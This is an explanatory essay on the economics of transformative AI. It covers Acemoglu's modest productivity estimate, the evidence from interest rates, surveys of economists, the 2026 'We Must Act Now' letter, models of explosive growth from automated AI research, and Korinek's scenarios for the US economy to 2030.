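The best-known skeptical estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the inputs used to produce it. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates savings on individual tasks to the productivity of the whole economy, and multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

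Acemoglu took his inputs from other studies. About 20% of work tasks in the US are exposed to AI, and companies could profitably use AI for about 23% of those, according to the summary in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the paper. For the other exposed tasks, MIT Sloan explains, the cost of implementing AI may exceed the benefit. That leaves 4.6% of the economy where AI could be used profitably. Acemoglu concluded that productivity would rise by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year, which implies an average cost saving of around 14% on the affected tasks. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he estimated that GDP would rise by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

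This approach is useful because it forces optimists to be specific. Besides pointing to impressive demonstrations, an economist who expects a boom has to explain whether AI will affect more tasks, save more money on each one, or raise output in some way the formula leaves out.

But the answer depends heavily on the inputs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from estimates of which tasks AI could perform and found productivity gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The top of that range is almost 20 times Acemoglu's figure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied Acemoglu's framework with its own measure of exposure, counting a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Karger and colleagues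 report a Wharton projection that AI will raise GDP by just 1.5% by 2035.

Acemoglu's calculation does not address AGI. The 20% figure describes the tasks that language models of GPT-4's generation could help with, while AGI could by definition do every intellectual task. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it would stop being reliable with that much of the economy affected. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also complains that Acemoglu sets aside AI's most important effects in a single sentence.

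So Acemoglu's estimate could be right for the AI he studied even if Korinek is right about AGI. They disagree if the estimate is a forecast of what will happen by about 2034, the date by which Korinek has called AGI probable. Growth that low would leave almost no room for AGI to arrive and spread through the economy before then. But Acemoglu's inputs hold AI close to its 2023 abilities, so his result is not evidence that AI will stay there.

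### What interest rates imply

Financial markets provide a more direct argument against early AGI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI, long-term interest rates would be high. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract their money. Investors also have a strong incentive to get this right, since anyone who foresaw a large rise in rates could profit by betting on it.

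*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applies this argument to US rates from May 2023, when the one-year rate was 1.2% after inflation and the 30-year rate was 1.6%. It calls the one-year rate "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years. The one-year rate is a strange choice, and the 30-year rate is more relevant, because someone who lends for a year has little reason to care about AGI in 2043.

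As a rough calculation, suppose AGI would make lenders so rich that a dollar repaid in 30 years would be worth almost nothing to them. If they thought this had a 10% chance of happening, they would need only about 0.35 percentage points more interest a year to compensate. At 80%, they would need more than five points. A 30-year rate of 1.6% is therefore compatible with the 10% minimum in Korinek's scenarios, but hard to reconcile with his 2024 view that AGI is "highly likely" within 20 years. Investors in 2023 apparently did not share that view.

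There are reasons to discount this evidence. Wages collapse in both of Korinek's AGI scenarios, and workers who expect that should save more, which would push interest rates down. Few investors want to make a bet that could take decades to pay off. The interest rate data are also more than three years old.

Korinek includes financial markets among the signs to watch for AGI, and agrees that interest rates may rise as people come to expect faster growth. But he says markets reflect what their participants expect and are "inherently noisy and prone to booms and busts". On this view, low rates show that investors do not expect AGI soon, which counts against Korinek's view only if investors understand AI better than he does. He is also cautious about optimistic markets. In April 2025, he said that the benefits of AI might not keep up with its costs, causing investment to fall, though he gave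 this a less than 20% chance of happening over the next 12 months.

### What economists expect

The best survey evidence suggests that economists now take rapid AI progress more seriously than Korinek's account implies. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. They described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked how likely each was. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In 2023, Korinek had given his five-year scenario a lower minimum probability, at least 10%.

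However, these economists do not expect AI to transform the economy. Their median forecast for growth was 2.5% a year, rising only to 3.5% in the rapid scenario. They were much less certain about that scenario, but their 80% range for growth in 2050 still reached only 7%. The reasons they gave were mostly slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an aging population.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about when it would arrive. They were testing the opposite view, which they attribute to a 2025 piece by the economist Tom Cunningham, that disagreement about AI's economic effects comes mainly from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. If their finding is right, Korinek has less to gain by persuading economists that AGI could come soon than by persuading them that it would matter to the economy.

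The survey may understate how dismissive the typical economist is, because its organizers chose economists who work on AI or technological change, as well as prominent names in the profession. Respondents may also have accepted the rapid scenario as a premise without working through what it would mean. Cunningham (2026) admits in *Taking AGI Literally* that he himself had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen, and that things "would go bananas" if it did. But the low forecasts could equally come from economists who have thought hard about AGI and see obstacles that Korinek's equation leaves out.

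Expecting AGI to take decades would not be a good reason to ignore it either. A commenter on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* points out that people routinely discuss the effects of climate change in 2050 and 2100.

### From a research agenda to an open letter

Korinek has also tried to make AGI a normal subject for economists to study. In November 2024, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) drafted a research agenda on transformative AI, with topics including growth, inequality, geopolitics, safety and well-being. The following September, the three worked with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the leading network of American economists, to hold a conference at Stanford that led to a volume of 16 studies.

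Erik Brynjolfsson opened the conference by asking the authors to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI exists and work out what it would do to their field. Korinek and Stiglitz had asked their readers to do much the same in 2017. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe this future only as a "non-zero probability scenario". The volume shows that prominent economists are willing to study AGI, but not that they expect it. Korinek told Sablik that the NBER's willingness to host such work had helped make the subject respectable.

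On July 13, 2026, Korinek helped release an open letter, "We Must Act Now", which he organized with Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Cunningham, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). He apparently signed it too, since SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) refers to more than 200 "other signatories" besides the four organizers. More than half of those were economists. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed, and The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* lists Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among them. Two days after its release, the letter had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

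The signatories agreed that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start preparing. Korinek had been arguing something close to this for years, but so many leading economists probably would not have signed such a statement in 2017.

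But "may" and "could" are weak words, and the signatories did not have to agree on a probability. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Half expected no net change, five losses and three gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). In his statement on the letter, Acemoglu welcomed the call to redirect AI to benefit workers and society. He could support that call without changing his estimate of 0.07% a year.

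## How fast the economy could change, and what holds it back

The economists surveyed in 2025 and 2026 thought that even rapid AI progress would add only about one percentage point to annual growth. Korinek thinks it could add far more. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, since updated), describes two ways this could happen. Machines could make more machines, or they could do the research that makes machines better.

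### Self-reproducing and self-improving machines

Today, a company that buys twice as many machines without hiring anyone usually gets less than twice the output, because somebody has to operate them. Growth therefore depends mostly on technology that makes each worker more productive, and in rich countries that productivity has risen by about 2% a year. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit output.

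Trammell and Korinek write output in that case as AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. A is the number of new machines one machine can build in a year. Even if A never changes, the stock of machines grows exponentially. If A rises, the growth rate keeps rising, which economists call explosive growth.

Natural resources would slow this down. In the version of the model with land, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. With technology improving by 1% a year, an economy where capital earns a third of income grows by 1.5% a year. If machines replaced labor, so that capital earned 95% of income and land earned 5%, growth would be 20% a year, and it would be steady rather than explosive. This assumes that land's share stays at 5%. If energy or minerals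 proved hard to replace, their share would rise and growth would be slower.

The effect of self-improving machines is harder to predict because new ideas tend to get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology across the economy by only about a third of a percent. If AI did all the research, a richer economy could pay for more of it, but each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research might not transform growth if people still had to do everything else.

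Research on AI's own inputs, such as chips and software, looks more promising. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that designs chips, so a 1% increase in research has come with a gain of about 5% in efficiency. For AI software, the gain from 1% more research appears to be slightly above 1%.

A simple equation shows why it matters whether the return is above or below 1%. Suppose technology A grows at the rate dA/dt = cA^(1+e), where c is a constant and e measures whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder. The illustrative figures below start from continuously compounded growth of 50% a year.

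| Value of e | Growth rate after 3 years | Technology after 3 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 16 times the initial level | Becomes infinite after 4 years |
| 0 | 50% | 4.5 times | Keeps growing at 50% |
| −0.5 | 29% | 3.1 times | Grows ever more slowly |

When e is positive, technology becomes infinite after 1/(e × initial growth rate) years, which growth theorists call a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Even with a positive e, the explosion can be slow. With e at 0.05, the same economy would take 40 years to reach the singularity.

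### The condition for explosive growth

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek co-wrote, models how much work AI would have to take over before growth exploded. The model has two kinds of feedback, one technological and one economic. In the technological one, better AI improves research on software, chips and everything else, which leads to better AI. In the economic one, higher output pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

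In a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, put the threshold at just 13% of tasks, if AI automates the same share in every sector. A simplified calculation, which is not their full model, shows how it can be so low. Count the AI workforce as the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the chips and of the software. Suppose this workforce grows by 1% and AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector. Then, eventually:

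- chips become 5f% more efficient;
- AI software becomes about f% more efficient;
- output rises by f%, which pays for f% more chips;
- better technology in the rest of the economy raises output by roughly another 0.5f%, after allowing for extra investment.

These add up to 7.5f%. If the total is more than 1%, each expansion of the AI workforce causes a larger one, and growth explodes. That happens when f is above 1/7.5, or about 13%.

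The three-year growth explosion that Korinek described to Cole assumes a different case, in which AI research is fully automated. The paper's abstract gives a longer timeline, with a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. In the simplified calculation, fully automating software research contributes about 1 and the 5% elsewhere adds about 0.3, for a total of about 1.3, which is comfortably above the threshold.

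The six years, like the three, begin only once that automation is complete. Partial automation might not be enough for explosive growth. If AI did half of software research and 5% of everything else, the total would be only about 0.8, and growth would rise without exploding.

The result is also sensitive to the return on software research. If the true figure were 0.6 rather than 1, even full automation would leave the total at about 0.9. Trammell and Korinek warn that the estimate does not account for other inputs. Researchers have had far more computing power for experiments every year, which may explain some of the progress credited to them.

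Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their 13% figure assumes AI can make up for a shortage of human work by doing more of its own tasks. The tasks that only people can do might instead become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues also say that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to explode. But growth could speed up well before the threshold, since they estimate that automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate.

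### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies have started to meet the condition. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which they did not do a year earlier. It forecasts that AI will do most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years.

Even if AI writes most of the code, somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running, wait for the results and work out what they mean. If AI makes coding almost instant but people still do this other work, the other work determines how fast research goes. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time. Even infinitely fast coding would then only double the project's speed. Benjamin Jones (2025) models this problem and finds that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs,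 how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

If AI could do all of the research, the number of researchers would no longer be a constraint. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of people doing research worldwide, and the capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

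It is unclear how much 10 million extra researchers would speed up progress. Davidson and colleagues use a standard growth model. Such models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges that assumption, because there may not be enough useful pieces of research for everyone to work on at once. For example, if the next experiment depends on the result of a three-month training run, a million more researchers cannot get that result sooner. The Epoch AI article still concludes that automated research would probably cause a technological explosion, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon it would happen.

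In their review, Korinek and Trammell write that human researchers can share ideas only slowly, by talking and writing, whereas AI could work as one large system and might divide up research more efficiently. They also describe a model in which the top speed of research is limited at any one time but rises as technology improves. They admit that "we can only speculate" about whether that would be enough for explosive growth. I would also call any precise number of years speculation.

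### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek's most recent work on the subject, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), covers a much shorter period. Published by the Anthropic Institute in September, it models the US economy up to the start of 2030. In the model, workers in cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, can lose tasks to AI. They make up 62% of employment. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, is not directly exposed.

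A scenario is a set of assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it saves each time, how often it works alone and how many new tasks it creates. The model then calculates what happens to output, wages and jobs. Displaced workers have to look for work, often in an unfamiliar occupation, so unemployment rises while they search.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
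|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario is only slightly more optimistic than Acemoglu's estimate. The extreme one would be unlike anything in economic history, but it does not produce the wage collapse in Korinek's work with Suh. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while other workers' wages are 33.6% higher because demand for their work rises and AI cannot do it. Total labor income barely changes, so almost all the extra output goes to owners of capital.

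The wage results depend on how quickly companies can add computers and other capital. In the extreme scenario, the main assumption about capital leads to an average wage 9.7% higher than without AI. If capital is much slower to expand, the average wage is 9.2% lower than without AI, and the GDP gain shrinks to 21%.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. Of the respondents, 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030, and 39% expected it to make Nobel-level scientific discoveries by then. Another 40% said it would never make such discoveries.

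The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. When Korinek and colleagues ran individual answers through their model, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario. The survey didn't ask about GDP, so this result should not count as a public forecast, and it covers only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The answers suggest that many Americans expect AI to become very capable but people to be slow to use it.

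### Why the two papers differ

In the extreme scenario, AI works alone on about 27% of the economy's tasks, twice the 13% threshold in the explosive-growth paper. Yet AI-driven innovation adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030. Korinek co-wrote both papers within a few months, but their results are very different.

The main reason is that AI affects research differently in the two models. In the scenarios model, research receives a fixed share of GDP, so AI helps only by making the economy richer. When GDP is about a third higher, so is the research budget. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but the gain takes decades to build up and reaches only 0.6% by 2030. Physical work also remains a bottleneck in research. In the explosive-growth paper, AI workers do research themselves, and their discoveries add to the AI workforce.

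The scenarios model leaves out that feedback. Research in the model does not improve AI, because the authors assume a speed of AI progress in advance. Any effect of AI improving itself has to be part of that assumption. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to the model, acknowledges that the extreme scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement. The model's small innovation effect is therefore not evidence that self-improving AI would have small effects.

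The two papers also treat bottlenecks differently. Korinek and colleagues assume, as Korinek and Suh did, that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Their model has no advanced robots, which is largely why they stop at 2030. That cutoff alone excludes the end of even a six-year explosion that began today, which would not finish until late 2032.

Korinek and colleagues say the innovation effects they estimate are probably a lower bound. More than one economist who commented on a draft thought it might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment. For the next three years, the scenarios are probably the better guide, because they include slow adoption and workers who need time to change occupations. They are little help in predicting what would happen once AI could do all of its own research.

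### Why AI is hard to see in the statistics

Korinek accepts that national statistics do not yet show the effects one would expect if AI is very powerful. He says this is partly because those statistics were never designed to track AI.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI economy*, treat AI as an economy of its own and estimate what it produces. Their companion policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), puts its size at about $250 billion in 2025, which is less than 1% of US GDP. One version of the abstract of *Measuring the AI Economy* gives these annual growth rates for 2024 and 2025:

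- Spending on AI computing grew by more than 140%.
- Computing capacity grew by more than 200%, because chips became more efficient.
- AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000%.

The last figure means output rose more than 21-fold each year. The growth is higher in the Peterson Institute's version, at more than 2,500%. Korinek and McKelvey get these numbers by tracking how quickly algorithms improve and how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance falls. They want statistics agencies to publish separate accounts for AI, so that governments can see a boom in the sector before it reaches the rest of the economy.

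The measure is useful for that, but it only partly answers the objection. It shows that the supply of AI is growing very fast, but not that customers are getting 21 times as much value from it. If AI had made banks, hospitals and factories much more productive, their output should have risen, and national statistics would include much of that increase. The statistics would still miss some benefits. On the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?* (Phillips and Korinek, 2026), Korinek pointed out that GDP leaves out the value people get from digital services beyond what they pay.

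A simpler explanation is that companies still use AI for very little of their work. Korinek and colleagues report that 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, most of them for only a few tasks. They estimate that by mid-2026 AI could help with tasks making up 14% of the economy's work, but that people used it only about a tenth of the time, or for 1.4% of all work. If AI saves 0.30 to 0.45 log points per task, as they assume, it would have raised productivity by only about 0.25 to 0.4% in total, or three to five months of ordinary growth. An effect that small would be very hard to find in national data.

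By 2030, the extreme scenario requires AI to be able to help with half of the economy's work and people to use it 60% of the time. New technologies have usually spread much more slowly, though people have taken up chatbots unusually fast. Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so today's weak statistics fit the extreme scenario about as well as the modest one.
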